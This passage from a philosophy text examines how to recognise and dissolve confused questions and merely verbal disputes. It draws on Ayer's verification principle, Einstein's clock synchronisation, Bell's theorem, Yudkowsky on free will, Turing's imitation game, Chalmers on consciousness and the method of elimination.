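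Another theory is that category mistakes have false presuppositions. On this theory, the question "What colour is the number two?" should be answered by pointing out that numbers have no colour, much as a question about the king of France's hair should be answered by pointing out that France has no king.

### The verification test

The logical positivists, whose movement began in Vienna in the 1920s, wanted a general test to separate factual claims from nonsense. They proposed that a factual claim is meaningful only if someone could verify it. Friedrich Waismann first stated this principle explicitly in 1930, according to *Verifiability Principle*, and A. J. Ayer made it famous in English with *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). Sacramento State's *Logical Positivism and Meaning* quotes Ayer's view that a claim compatible with every possible future experience is either a tautology or "a mere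 pseudoproposition".

Ayer thought a claim could be meaningful even if nobody yet had the means to verify it. He counted "there are mountains on the far side of the moon" as meaningful because he knew what an observer there would have to see. A Soviet probe photographed the far side in 1959.

If verifying a claim means proving it conclusively, the verification test excludes too much. General laws would be meaningless, since no number of deaths can prove that all human beings are mortal. Claims about the remote past would be meaningless too. Walford, in *Language, Yes, But Truth?*, says that Ayer therefore adopted a weaker sense of verification, in which observations only have to be relevant to whether the claim is true.

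Ayer tried to define relevance, but his definitions excluded too little. In 1936 he accepted any claim that, together with other premises, implies an observation that those premises do not imply alone. Every claim passes this test. For example, "the Absolute is lazy" passes because, together with "if the Absolute is lazy, this is white," it implies that this is white.

In the second edition (1946), Ayer restricted which other premises could be used. A claim is directly verifiable if it reports an observation, or if we can combine it with reports of observations to deduce another that does not follow from those reports alone. A claim is indirectly verifiable if we can combine it with other premises to deduce something directly verifiable that does not follow from those premises alone. Each of the other premises must be true by definition or itself verifiable.

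Church (1949), in *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic*, a two-page review, showed that this version also lets in almost anything. His argument works for any claim S, such as "the Absolute is lazy", and any three unrelated observations, such as that it is raining, that the kettle is whistling and that the cat is asleep. We combine them into a further claim, C:

Either it is not raining and the kettle is whistling, or the cat is asleep and S is false.

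If it is raining, C implies that the cat is asleep. The rain alone does not imply anything about the cat, so C is directly verifiable. If S is true, C implies that the kettle is whistling. C does not imply this without S, so S is indirectly verifiable, and the claim that the Absolute is lazy therefore counts as factual.

For some choices of S, C alone implies that the kettle is whistling. But then the denial of S, combined with the fact that the cat is asleep, implies it too, so the denial of S is directly verifiable. So for any claim, either it or its denial passes Ayer's test.

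Russell pointed out in 1947 that the principle also has odd results when applied to life after death. If people survive death, they will eventually have evidence of it, so the claim that they do seems verifiable. If they don't, nobody will ever have evidence of that, so the denial seems meaningless. But it is hard to see how a claim could be meaningful if its denial is not. Russell also thought it "clearly significant" to say that the world existed before there was life.

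The verification principle even seems to make itself meaningless, because no observation could verify it and it does not look like a tautology. Ayer replied that he meant it as a definition. His opponents then needed a reason to adopt it, and a definition that counts "the Absolute is lazy" as meaningful is not much use for excluding metaphysics.

### Imagining an answer

One rule of thumb is to try to describe a state of the world that would make the answer yes. The online essay *Wrong Questions*, from Read the Sequences, treats it as a good sign that a question is confused if nobody can even imagine a specific state of affairs that would answer it. Nobody will ever find out what Queen Elizabeth I thought when she woke up on her fortieth birthday, but there is nothing wrong with the question, because we can easily imagine answers, such as that she had slept badly.

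The description must do more than repeat the question. Suppose someone says that "the Absolute is lazy" would be true if the Absolute were lazy. She has not described anything. She would have to say what else would be different if the sentence were true, and if she cannot, it is fair to ask what she is claiming. She does not have to say how anyone could find out whether it is true.

Failing this test is much weaker evidence than passing it. The essay concludes that the question of why anything exists at all must rest on a confusion, because no answer seems imaginable. But a question may make sense even when people lack the concepts they need to imagine its answer. It made sense to ask why the sun shines in 1600, although no astronomer then could have described a nuclear reaction.

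The test also suits some questions better than others. Floridi (2013), in *What Is a Philosophical Question?*, distinguishes questions answerable by observation or calculation from open questions, on which informed and reasonable people may disagree even when they have all the facts. If Alice and Bob disagree about how many guests came to their party, at least one of them is wrong, but perhaps neither is wrong if they disagree about whether it should have been on Friday or Saturday. That second question is clearly still meaningful. For a question about what to do, it is more useful to try to imagine a reason for one answer, and for a question in mathematics, one can try to imagine a proof.

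### Einstein's distant clocks

Albert Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity shows how much someone can learn by asking what would make a statement true. He began with the statement that a train arrives at seven o'clock, which means that the train arrives at the same time as the small hand of a watch points to seven. This is clear enough if the watch is at the station, but less clear if the watch is on Earth and the event is on the moon.

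A second clock on the moon does not help unless it agrees with the one on Earth, and to say that distant clocks agree is to say that they show the same reading at the same time. Einstein avoided this circle with a procedure. Someone sends a flash of light from clock A to clock B, where a mirror reflects it back to A. Clock A shows t₁ when the light leaves and t₃ when it returns, and clock B shows t₂ when the light reaches the mirror. By definition, the two clocks agree if

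t₂ − t₁ = t₃ − t₂

If the flash leaves Earth at seven o'clock and returns 2.6 seconds later, a clock on the moon should have shown 1.3 seconds past seven when the light arrived there. The definition assumes that light takes as long to reach the moon as to come back. We could check this assumption directly only if we already had clocks on Earth and the moon that agreed. Philosophers still dispute whether the assumption is only a convention.

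Einstein combined this procedure with the principle that light has the same speed for everyone who moves at a constant velocity, and concluded that whether two events are simultaneous depends on whose motion we take as the standard. Suppose that people on Earth use this method and find that an explosion on Earth and another on the moon happened at the same time. The crew of a spaceship travelling from the Earth towards the moon at 60 per cent of the speed of light, using the same method with their own clocks, will find that the explosion on the moon happened about one second earlier than the one on Earth. Neither group has made a mistake, just as two people standing in different places can both be right when they disagree about which of two trees is on the left.

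Einstein could not have reached this conclusion by analysing the concept alone. If signals could travel infinitely fast, people could use them to set every clock in the universe, and all observers would agree about what happened at the same time. Asking for a procedure revealed a hidden assumption, but he needed physics to show that it was false. He did not call simultaneity meaningless, and physicists still use the concept, but they specify which observer's clocks they mean.

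### A checklist

The examples so far suggest four checks for a puzzling question:

1. Do the terms refer to anything? A clear definition is not enough. Russell made this point about the argument that the most perfect Being must exist because existence is a perfection. Before using the phrase as a premise, someone has to prove that there is such a being.
2. Is there a procedure for comparing cases? To ask whether one thing is later, colder or larger than another, we need some way to put things in order.
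3. Is this case inside the range where the procedure works?
4. If the question is about going beyond a limit, does the limit come from a definition, from a law of nature, or only from the record so far?

| Question | Reason | What sets the limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is any place north of the North Pole? | "North" means towards the pole, so every direction along the ground there is south | A definition | No, and no explorer could find one |
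| Is it ever five o'clock on the sun? | The time of day depends on where the sun is in the sky | There is no limit, but the case is outside the range | No answer until someone adopts a convention |
| Is anything larger than the largest whole number? | Adding one to any whole number gives a larger one, so the phrase refers to nothing | There is no limit | False presupposition |
| Can anything travel faster than light? | We can time things over a known distance | A law of nature, as far as we know | Meaningful, and probably no for matter and signals in a vacuum |
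| Could anyone be taller than the tallest living person? | We can measure people's heights | Only the record so far | Yes |
| Can anything be colder than absolute zero? | Two procedures give different verdicts on negative temperatures | Theory, if "colder" refers to heat flow | No by heat flow, yes by the number in kelvin |

The question about the sun comes from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. He imagines someone who says it is five o'clock on the sun if it is the same time there as it is here at five o'clock. He was criticising people who think they can explain what another person's pain is by saying it is the same as their own. We can use Einstein's procedure to work out what happens on the sun while a clock in London shows five, but it is five o'clock only in London. We could adopt a convention for the sun, as people have done for the South Pole, where the time zones meet.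 The American research station there keeps New Zealand time because its flights come from New Zealand, not because that is the correct time at the pole.

The question of whether anything can travel faster than light is different because we know what it would be like to discover that something does. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos had travelled the 730 kilometres from CERN to a laboratory in Italy about 60 nanoseconds faster than light would have. The main cause turned out to be a loose fibre-optic cable. Physicists took the report seriously enough to look for an error, but nobody would need to check the instruments of an explorer who claimed to have gone north from the North Pole.

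The question about height has two readings, like the guest's remark about the yacht. By definition, no living person can be taller than whoever is the tallest at the time. But someone could be taller than today's tallest person is now. Robert Wadlow, who died in 1940, was 2.72 metres tall, which is taller than anyone alive today. Someone who confuses the two readings may think that a mere record is impossible to beat.

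### A question dismissed too soon

The second check can make us dismiss a good question, because a procedure may exist that nobody has thought of yet. Einstein spent much of his later life asking whether particles have definite properties before anyone measures them. Quantum mechanics generally gives only the probabilities of results, and he suspected that it left something out. Wolfgang Pauli, another founder of quantum mechanics, wrote to Max Born in 1954 that Einstein's questions were like the old question of how many angels can sit on the point of a needle. Pauli saw no reason to worry about whether something exists if nobody can know anything about it.

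In 1964, John Bell found a way to test an important version of the question. David Mermin later simplified the argument, which we can describe with pairs of photons (particles of light) that fly apart towards two filters. Experimenters can set each filter to 0, 60 or 120 degrees, and each photon either passes or is blocked. The photons in a suitably prepared pair always do the same thing if the filters are at the same angle. The natural explanation is that both photons carry the same instructions for whether to pass at each of the three angles.

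There are only two possible instructions, so at least two of the three angles must have the same one. If the experimenters choose two different angles at random, the photons should therefore do the same thing at least a third of the time. Quantum mechanics predicts that they will do so only a quarter of the time.

Experimenters have tested closely related predictions since 1972, and the results overwhelmingly support quantum mechanics. In 2015, several groups closed the main remaining loopholes. The photons therefore do not carry such instructions, unless the setting of one filter can affect the distant photon faster than light, or something connects the experimenters' choices with the photons in advance. David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics accepts faster-than-light influences and gives particles definite positions at all times, so physicists have not settled every form of Einstein's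 question. But Einstein wanted definite properties without such influences, which he called "spooky", and the experiments are very strong evidence that this is impossible.

Einstein's question would have passed the test of imagining an answer, since we can easily picture photons that carry instructions. It failed the check for a procedure in 1954 only because Bell had not yet found one. So if a question fails that check, we should look for a procedure before calling the question meaningless. We have much better grounds for dismissing a question if we can show that one of its terms refers to nothing, or that a definition already rules out what it asks about.

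## What is the difference between answering a question and dissolving it?

Pauli dismissed Einstein's question about particles without explaining why it had bothered Einstein for so long. Even a justified dismissal often leaves people as puzzled as before. Dissolving a question requires showing that it needs no answer as it stands and explaining why it seemed to need one.

Suppose a child asks what stops people in Australia from falling off the Earth. Someone trying to answer the question would look for something that holds them on. Someone else might dissolve it by telling her that "down" means towards the centre of the Earth, so Australians have nowhere to fall. She was confused because down is the same direction in every room she has been in. A third person might replace her question with a better one, such as why things fall towards the centre of the Earth. That question has an answer,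 but it won't help a child who still thinks Australians are upside down.

### Confusions about language

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that philosophical problems arise when we misunderstand how our language works, and that they should disappear completely once we understand it. In the *Blue Book*, which he dictated to students in 1933–34, he discusses St Augustine's puzzle about how people can measure time, as they do when they boil an egg. The past has gone, the future has not arrived, and the present has no length, so there seems to be nothing to measure.

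Wittgenstein thought Augustine had in mind the way we measure lengths. To measure a table, we need both ends present at once. If time were a belt moving past a narrow slit, we could not hold a ruler against it, because we would see only a small part at any moment. But we measure time by starting a clock at one event and reading it at another, and the first event can be over by then. This diagnosis explains both what is wrong with Augustine's argument and why it is persuasive, since we use the word "measure" for both procedures.

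Rudolf Carnap was harsher in *Pseudoproblems in Philosophy* (1928). He imagined two geographers looking for a mountain in Africa that may be only a legend. One is a realist, who believes physical things exist independently of anyone's mind, and the other is an idealist, who denies this. They will agree about whether the mountain is there and, if so, about its location and height. They disagree only about whether it is real in the philosophers' sense, and Carnap argued that this dispute has no factual content because no experience could bear on it.

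This argument relies on the verification test, which Ayer never managed to state in a form that worked. It also doesn't explain why the geographers seemed to disagree. Carnap suggested in 1932 that metaphysics expresses an attitude to life, as music does, and that metaphysicians mistake the expression for a theory. Perhaps some do, but this explains only their motives. Unlike Wittgenstein's comparison with the ruler, it doesn't identify the step at which a careful thinker goes wrong.

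### Explaining the feeling of a question

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, set a stricter standard in *Dissolving the Question* (2008). He argues that proving a question meaningless may help no more than answering it, because the proof does not explain why people believe there is a question. If nobody has free will, for example, we still need to explain what happens in the mind of someone who thinks she has it. Yudkowsky wants a step-by-step account of how the mind produces this impression, in terms that are not themselves confusing.

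He does not accept an evolutionary story as a substitute. Someone might claim that hunter-gatherers who believed in free will were more optimistic and so had more children. Even if this were true, it would explain only why the belief spread, not how a brain produces it.

According to Yudkowsky, anyone who still has a vague sense of an unanswered question has not dissolved it. He admits that losing this sense doesn't mean the question has been dissolved, since people can feel satisfied too soon. His test may also be too strict. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them, even though she no longer wonders which is longer. Since the impression can remain after the question is gone, it seems better to ask whether she still wants to find anything out.

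### The tree that nobody hears

In *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, Yudkowsky recalls a real argument about whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. One person said it does, just like any other falling tree, and the other asked how there could be a sound that no one hears.

The tree makes the air vibrate, and nobody hears it. The answer is yes if "sound" means vibrations and no if it means the experience of hearing. Neither person doubts either fact, so a microphone in the forest would not settle their argument. Yudkowsky accepts the usual verdict that they are arguing about the definition of a word, but he wants to know why people get into such arguments and why the question can still seem open to someone who knows both facts.

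His explanation uses an imaginary factory that sorts two kinds of object. "Bleggs" are blue, egg-shaped and furry, glow in the dark and contain vanadium. "Rubes" are red, cube-shaped and smooth, do not glow and contain palladium. But about 2 per cent of the blue eggs contain palladium. If a worker wants to know which bin one of these eggs belongs in, she should treat it as a rube, because the bins are for separating the metals. If she wants to know whether it will glow, she should treat it as a blegg, because these eggs are as likely to glow as the others. Once she knows the egg's colour, shape, texture, glow and metal, she would learn nothing more by asking whether it is a blegg, but she may still feel that there is a question about what it really is.

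In *Neural Categories*, Yudkowsky compares two networks that could predict an object's unknown features from its known ones. In the first, each of the five features has its own unit, connected to every other unit. This takes 10 connections, and 100 features would take 4,950. In the second, each feature is connected only to a central unit that represents the category, so five features need 5 connections and 100 features need 100. Signals in the first network may bounce around for a long time before they settle, while in the second they travel from the known features to the centre and out to the unknown ones. Yudkowsky guesses that the brain is closer to the second design because that design is faster and needs fewer connections.

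In the first network, every unit corresponds to something the worker can check. The second network has a central unit that corresponds to nothing she can check, so its state can still vary after she has checked everything else. Yudkowsky proposes that this extra unit makes people feel there is still a question about whether the object is really a blegg.

The same explanation works for the tree. Vibrations and experiences of hearing usually occur together, so a brain of the second kind would connect both to a central unit for "sound". The falling tree produces one without the other, so the unit gets conflicting input. A person with such a brain would feel unsure whether there was a sound, even though she knew all the facts. Someone whose unit responded mainly to vibrations would presumably feel sure that there was. Neither would notice that the feeling came from how her brain sorts things,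 because people see a green cup or hear a sound without experiencing the category as a category.

Yudkowsky's proposal is only a sketch. He says that neither network is biologically realistic, and he describes no experiment that tests the proposal. But it does predict that a case will seem puzzling when it has only some of the features that normally go together. For example, people argued about whether Pluto is a planet even though they agreed about its orbit and shape, whereas nobody argues about whether a thunderclap that wakes the whole street is a sound. Other mechanisms that represent a category separately from its features would make the same prediction, so the general explanation could be right even if this particular network is wrong.

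### Why do I think I have free will?

The facts about free will are harder to list. In *Righting a Wrong Question*, Yudkowsky suggests asking "Why do I think I have free will?" instead of "Do I have free will?" The new question must have an answer even if free will is an incoherent idea, because the belief exists and something caused it.

His own answer, in *Possibility and Could-ness*, starts from simple planning programs. A programmer specifies a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, and the program searches for a series of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In one method, the program keeps a growing list of states it has found a way to reach. Similarly, a driver who knows the way from San Jose to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Berkeley can conclude, before setting out, that she can get from San Jose to Berkeley. The program has to label its basic actions as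 available from the beginning, or it would have nothing to search.

Suppose a woman is choosing between porridge and toast. On Yudkowsky's account, her brain labels both as reachable, works out what would follow from each, compares the results and selects toast. She experiences the label on porridge as the feeling "I could have porridge." The process may be deterministic, meaning that earlier events and the laws of nature fix its outcome, but her brain still has to consider both options to find out which is better.

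If someone tells her that her choice was determined, she will probably take this to mean that porridge was impossible. Her brain also labels some options impossible, such as porridge when the cupboard is empty, but it did not label porridge that way this morning. Determinism therefore seems to contradict her experience. Yudkowsky removes the conflict by expanding "I could have had porridge" into "I could have had porridge if I had wanted it." This can be true even if the laws of physics guaranteed that she would want toast.

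The computer scientist John McCarthy had reached a similar view in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005). He suggested that a deterministic mechanism makes a person's choices, but that the options come from an earlier stage that treats them all as open. In his account, people feel free because they can observe this earlier stage by introspection. *Solution to the free will homework problem* describes a reading group that attempted the same exercise and devised an algorithm that answers yes to "Could I have eaten something different for breakfast today?" The members were much less sure that people think this way. Yudkowsky's planner has the same weakness, since several algorithms could produce the belief, and it would take experiments to find out which one people use.

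An incompatibilist, who thinks nobody has free will if determinism is true, can accept the whole story about the planner but would object to the words "if I had wanted it". Keith Lehrer described a man who is offered a bowl of red sweets but has a morbid aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot choose to, so it seems wrong to say he could have taken one. According to the incompatibilist, determinism would put all of us in this position whenever we turned something down. Peter van Inwagen gave a general version of the argument in 1983. If determinism is true, our actions follow from the laws of nature and events before we were born. Neither is up to us, so our actions are not up to us either.

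Yudkowsky replies in *The Ultimate Source* that people look for a source of control beyond their own motives because no single motive controls them. He compares this to confusing a hand with its fingers. On his view, a person's will is her motives and the way they combine. He adds in *Thou Art Physics* that physics includes our decisions and does not explain them away. This is a good reply to somebody who imagines an extra chooser inside her head, but van Inwagen's argument does not mention one. Van Inwagen could agree that the woman's motives are her will and still deny that she controls what was settled before she was born.

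A compatibilist, who thinks free will and determinism can both be real, has a better reply. If the bread had been mouldy, the woman would have chosen porridge, while the man with the aversion would have refused the sweets even if he had an excellent reason to take one. Perhaps being sensitive to reasons, as the woman is, is all the control people need to be responsible for what they do. But no description of how brains make plans could establish that claim about responsibility.

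Yudkowsky's proposed dissolution therefore implies an answer. He told his readers not to argue that free will is compatible with determinism, but his expansion of "could" makes the two compatible. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume defended much the same view. That view may well be correct, and the planner helps explain why people wrongly think that determinism would leave them nothing to decide. LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, gives free will as an arguable example of a question that has an answer but also needs dissolving.

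### Turing's replacement

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) considered approaching the question "Can machines think?" by defining "machine" and "think" according to ordinary usage, but objected that this would turn the question into an opinion poll. He believed the question was "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with one about a game.

A man, a woman and an interrogator play Turing's imitation game. The interrogator sits in a separate room and exchanges typed messages with the other two to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in the paper, a man plays the woman's role. People now usually describe the game as an attempt to tell a human from a machine.

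Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling computer from human after five minutes. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of the game with the language model GPT-4.5, which they had instructed to adopt a persona. Given five minutes to choose between the model and a real person, interrogators picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time. This goes well beyond Turing's prediction, but people still disagree about whether such models think. In *Was the Turing test always meaningless?*, the science writer Ball treats the claim that they think like humans as a sign of gullibility.

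The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had already raised the main objection in 1949, when he said that no machine could equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. If he was right, the game tests only what a machine can write, while the original question was also about what produces the words.

Turing replied that by this standard, the only way to know that another person thinks would be to be that person. In practice, we rely on conversation. An examiner questions a student to find out whether she understands something or has just memorised it, and Turing imagined asking a machine in the same way why its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day. This is a good defence of treating conversation as evidence of thinking, but it doesn't show that the two are the same thing. We also know that other people's brains are like ours, which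 is evidence we lack about machines.

Turing admitted that the new question differs from the old one in another way. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose the game because what it does is so unlike what people do. Similarly, a man who pretended to be a machine would give himself away by his slow arithmetic. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble us if a machine can play well.

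Turing also acknowledged that we cannot completely abandon the original question, because people will disagree about whether the new one is an appropriate substitute. That depends on what they wanted to know. His question is an improvement for someone who needs a machine to answer letters, but it doesn't address Jefferson's question of whether a machine could feel grief or pleasure.

### When explaining a belief does not refute it

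Yudkowsky's method traces the causes of a belief, but those causes may include the thing the belief is about. His example is his belief that he is wearing socks, which he can trace back to the socks. But if a traveller in the desert sees a mirage of a lake, the explanation of what she sees does not include a lake. It is sometimes hard to tell which kind of explanation we have.

The most difficult case is consciousness. *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 2018) distinguishes the "hard problem" of explaining why processes in the brain are accompanied by experience, such as the feeling of pain, from the "meta-problem" of explaining why people think there is a hard problem. The meta-problem looks more manageable because saying that consciousness is mysterious is behaviour, and scientists can presumably explain behaviour by finding the mechanism that produces it.

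Philosophers called illusionists hold that a solution to the meta-problem would dissolve the hard problem. If we could explain all our beliefs about consciousness without assuming that anyone is conscious, illusionists could argue that we have no good reason to hold those beliefs, much as an atheist might argue against religious belief after explaining it without assuming that any gods exist.

Chalmers replies that something can exist even if an explanation leaves it out. A neuroscientist could explain a woman's belief that there is a table in front of her by describing events in her brain, without mentioning the table. The belief would still be justified as long as the table caused those events. Similarly, consciousness might help produce our beliefs about it, even if a scientist could describe the process without mentioning consciousness.

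Chalmers concedes that the comparison does not remove all the discomfort. The structure of the brain's processes seems to explain nearly all of people's beliefs about consciousness, and the same structure could apparently exist without consciousness. If so, it would be a strange coincidence that these beliefs are true. He concludes that anyone who believes in consciousness should try to show how it helps produce these beliefs.

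Chalmers also argues that illusionists can dissolve the hard problem only by denying that anyone feels pain in the ordinary sense, and he thinks it is obvious that people do. If illusionists say only that people are wrong to think pain is non-physical, they still accept that people feel pain, and we can still ask why certain brain processes come with that feeling.

Illusionists accept that it seems obvious that we have experiences. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), Frankish grants that this intuition is powerful, but thinks it is more rational not to trust it while neuroscience is so undeveloped. François Kammerer argues in *How can you be so sure?* (2022) that opponents of illusionism cannot support the claim that we have experiences in the way their argument needs. But in *Can you believe it?* (2018), he had also given illusionists the demanding task of explaining why this illusion is so much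 harder to give up than others, since we can easily believe that the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal, but hardly anyone can believe that their toothache does not hurt.

The two people arguing about the tree agree on all the facts, but Chalmers and the illusionists disagree about whether the facts include the feeling of pain. Explaining why people say they are in pain cannot settle this by itself, so nobody has yet dissolved the hard problem, though someone still may.

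### What a dissolution has to show

The first step in dissolving a question is to show that no fact is missing, by listing everything the question could be about and settling each item. People on both sides should be able to accept this list. If one side has to give up its position to accept it, as an incompatibilist about free will does when "could" is taken to mean "could, if I had wanted", then the supposed dissolution is an answer and needs its own argument.

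Second, dissolving a question requires explaining why it seemed to need an answer. The explanation should be specific enough to predict which similar questions will also puzzle people, though it does not have to describe neurons, as the child's question about Australia shows. It must also work without assuming that the question has an answer. Otherwise the puzzlement may be a correct response to something real, as Yudkowsky's belief about his socks is.

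The explanation of why temperature seems to jump from infinity to minus infinity meets both requirements. Physicists on both sides of the dispute over entropy can agree that nothing in the system itself jumps. The explanation also predicts that the same puzzle will arise wherever someone divides by a quantity that passes through zero, as with the reversing car.

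## How can one tell when a disagreement is only about words?

Two people may argue about whether a tree makes a sound when it falls in an empty forest. If they agree that the air vibrated and that nobody heard it, they disagree only about the word "sound". This is harder to tell in other arguments, because people rarely start by listing the facts they agree on, and they tend to assume that everyone means the same thing by a familiar word.

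William James gave the best-known example of a disagreement that is only about words in *Pragmatism* (1907). On a camping trip, he found his companions arguing about a squirrel on a tree trunk. A man walks round the tree to get a look at the squirrel, but it moves just as fast on the far side, keeping the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? James replied that this depends on what they meant by "go round". The man is north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, so in one sense he goes round it. But he is never beside it or behind it, because its belly always faces him, so in another sense he does not. James thought that this distinction left them nothing to argue about. One or two of them objected that he was dodging the question and said they meant plain English "round".

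### What makes a dispute verbal

Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* classes a dispute over a sentence as broadly verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. Whether a dispute is verbal therefore depends on the parties as well as the sentence. If James's companions had agreed that the man went round some animal but disagreed about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse, they could have had a factual dispute over the same sentence.

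On one simpler definition, a dispute is verbal if the parties define the disputed sentence differently but agree on whether each resulting statement is true. But people can use a word differently without having a definition of it. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, calls the whale a fish while accepting that it has lungs and warm blood, and he does not need a definition of "fish" to use the word differently from Linnaeus.

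On another definition, a disagreement is only about words when the parties use the same sentence to make different claims, so that what one asserts is not what the other denies. Chalmers tests this with a variant of James's story. Suppose both parties want to use "go round" as their community does, like the campers who meant plain English, and the community uses it only for passing from north to east to south to west. Then both parties' words have that meaning, even though one of them is mistaken about it. One asserts exactly what the other denies, and one of them is right, so the definition doesn't cover their dispute. Yet the dispute is as pointless as the original, since they agree about how the man and the squirrel moved and a good dictionary could settle it. Chalmers's own definition covers this case because the parties disagree about what "go round" means in their community.

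Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, borrows a more realistic example from the philosopher Brendan Balcerak Jackson. An American says that more than seven billion people live on Earth. A German speaker replies, in English, that there are far fewer, because he thinks "billion" means a million million, like the German "Billion". His reply is false, but he may be well informed about the world's population.

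Cohnitz objects that Chalmers's definition requires speakers to have beliefs about what their words mean, while young children use words before they can think about meanings. Chalmers has a fallback test that avoids this problem. A dispute counts as verbal if reasonable parties would agree about the sentence once they agreed about what the word means. He considers this only a rough test, because it can wrongly count a factual dispute as verbal. Agreeing about the word might make the parties so cooperative that they stopped arguing about the facts as well.

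### The method of elimination

James resolved the dispute about the squirrel by distinguishing two meanings, but people often cannot say what they mean by a word. Chalmers's method of elimination does not require them to. It has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word, together with any undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still dispute, and that is part of what they were arguing about.
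3. If a word in the new sentence also looks suspicious, ban it too and repeat.

If the parties stop using the disputed word and find a clear factual disagreement, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about that instead. If they find none, it was probably verbal. For example, people who argue about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can argue instead about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife.

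Chalmers suggests a test for whether the new sentence is part of the original dispute. If the parties agreed that the new sentence was true, they should also agree that the original was true, and likewise if they agreed that it was false. Vermeulen (2013), in *Words Matter*, points out that the first half of this test is too strong, because a dispute can have several parts. Two jurors might come to agree that the defendant stabbed the victim, which was part of their dispute, but still disagree about whether he meant to kill, and so about whether he is a murderer. Vermeulen proposes dropping that half of the test, which leaves the method intact.

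Another difficulty is that the word causing the trouble may not appear in the dispute. Vermeulen discusses an example from the philosopher Carrie Jenkins in which two people disagree about whether scepticism is mistaken. They disagree only because they understand "knowledge" differently, but neither of them uses that word, so banning it would not occur to them at first. If they ban "scepticism", however, they will probably have to talk about what people can know, and can then ban "know" as well.

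### Is Pluto a planet?

Suppose one astronomer says that Pluto is a planet and another denies it. When they describe Pluto without the word "planet", they agree that it orbits the Sun, that its own gravity has made it nearly round, and that it shares its part of the solar system with many similar bodies. More data would not settle their disagreement. Both could accept every picture a spacecraft took when it flew past Pluto in 2015, including those of ice mountains and a glacier of frozen nitrogen.

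The two astronomers may still disagree about other questions. Chalmers mentions the questions of whether astronomers should use their terms in whatever way is most useful for science and whether they should respect tradition. Settling one of these might well lead the two to agree about Pluto, but only by settling how to use the word "planet", so Chalmers does not count these questions as part of a dispute about Pluto itself.

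The remaining question is what "planet" ought to mean. Chalmers considers this a substantive question, and places it in what Charles Sanders Peirce called "the ethics of terminology". Someone who studies how planets form may want a word for bodies that dominate their orbits, while a geologist may want one for any body large enough to be round. They can sensibly argue about which use of the word would help more people, though they wouldn't learn anything new about Pluto from the answer.

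### Questions of the form "What is X?"

Chalmers thinks that philosophers' disputes over questions of the form "What is X?", such as "What is justice?" or "What is knowledge?", are especially likely to be verbal. He recommends a variant of the method for these disputes, called the subscript gambit. The parties ban the word X and name their two proposed answers X₁ and X₂. They then check whether they disagree about anything they can state with the new terms.

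A disagreement about the word "justified", from the definition of knowledge that Gettier attacked, may well be only about words. Suppose one philosopher calls a belief justified if it is rationally based on evidence the believer has (justified₁), and another calls it justified if the believer formed it by a method that tends to produce true beliefs (justified₂). Charles doesn't know that his rewired brain always gives him correct beliefs about the temperature. Those beliefs are justified₂ but not justified₁. If the two philosophers agree about this, and also agree that people with justified₁ beliefs have good reasons for them and that people with justified₂ beliefs usually get things right, they were arguing only about the word. But if one thinks that Charles ought to trust his sense of temperature and the other thinks he ought not to, they have a real disagreement, which they can discuss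 without arguing about "justified".

They might protest that they still disagree about which of the two is *really* justification. Chalmers replies that this can only be a question about how people use the word or about their ordinary concept, which linguists and psychologists could investigate. He imagines a prize that someone will pay only if James's man goes round the squirrel. Money would depend on the answer, but the judges could find it just by settling what "go round" means. But if the path of an asteroid heading for Earth depended on the position of one particle, nobody could locate the particle by settling what a word means.

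This is a good reply when the parties agree about everything else. In philosophy they rarely do, so the subscripts usually help more with finding out what a dispute is about than with ending it. For instance, disputes about free will often turn into disputes about moral responsibility.

### Partly verbal disputes and words that matter

A dispute can also be partly verbal. In one of Vermeulen's examples, Hanna says that John has no car. Muriel, who has confused the English words "car" and "cat", replies that he does have one. She means that he has a cat, which Hanna need not deny. But Muriel also believes that John has just bought a BMW, so even after they clear up the confusion, they will still disagree about whether he has a car.

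Differences in meaning can also hide a disagreement. Two voters may both praise a politician as "liberal", though one means she favours free markets and the other means she favours more public spending.

Some disputes are about a word and are still worth having. In 1893, the United States Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were fruit or vegetables, because the law taxed imported vegetables but not fruit. Nobody disputed the botany, but the court decided that tomatoes were vegetables in the ordinary sense of the word, so the tax applied. The meaning of a word can also matter in a contract. Chalmers mentions the Monty Python sketch in which a man who has paid for an argument complains that he is getting only contradiction. Whether he has received what he paid for depends on what counts as an argument.

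Words used to condemn are another exception. If the public comes to call a method of interrogation "torture", this may change how people feel about it and what a government can do. So even after a philosopher has distinguished several senses of "torture" and said which of them apply to the method, telling the two sides that they agree about the facts isn't enough to settle their dispute. Chalmers reserves the term "merely verbal" for disputes in which nothing important depends on the word.

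### When the vocabulary runs out

The method of elimination can give the wrong result if a language has too few words. If people had only one moral word, "good", they could not state any moral disagreement without it, but they might still disagree about what is good.

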